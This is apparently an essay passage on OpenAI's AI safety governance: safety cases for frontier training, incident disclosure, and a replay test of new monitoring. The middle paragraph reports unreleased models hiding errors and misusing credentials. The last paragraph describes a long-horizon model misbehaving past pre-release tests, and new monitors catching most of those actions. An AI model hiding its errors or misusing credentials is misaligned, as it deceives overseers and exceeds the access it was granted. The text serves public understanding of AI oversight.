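A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should produce documents of this kind before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour, which makes AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The proposal is closer to drug approval than most earlier AI precautions are, but the developer both writes the case and judges whether it is good enough.

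OpenAI has also set up a system for disclosing incidents. In September it published six cases in which unreleased models misbehaved, for instance by hiding errors or misusing credentials (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. Unlike American pilots, who can report to NASA instead of their regulator, OpenAI employees report mistakes to their own employer. The New York and California laws partly make up for this by requiring developers to report the most serious incidents to the state.

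OpenAI, which built these measures, ran the only before-and-after test of them. Before it disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI had let some staff use a model designed to work on one task for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model failed in ways that the pre-release tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests and monitoring. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. This result is encouraging, but the replays used situations OpenAI already knew about, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of failure.
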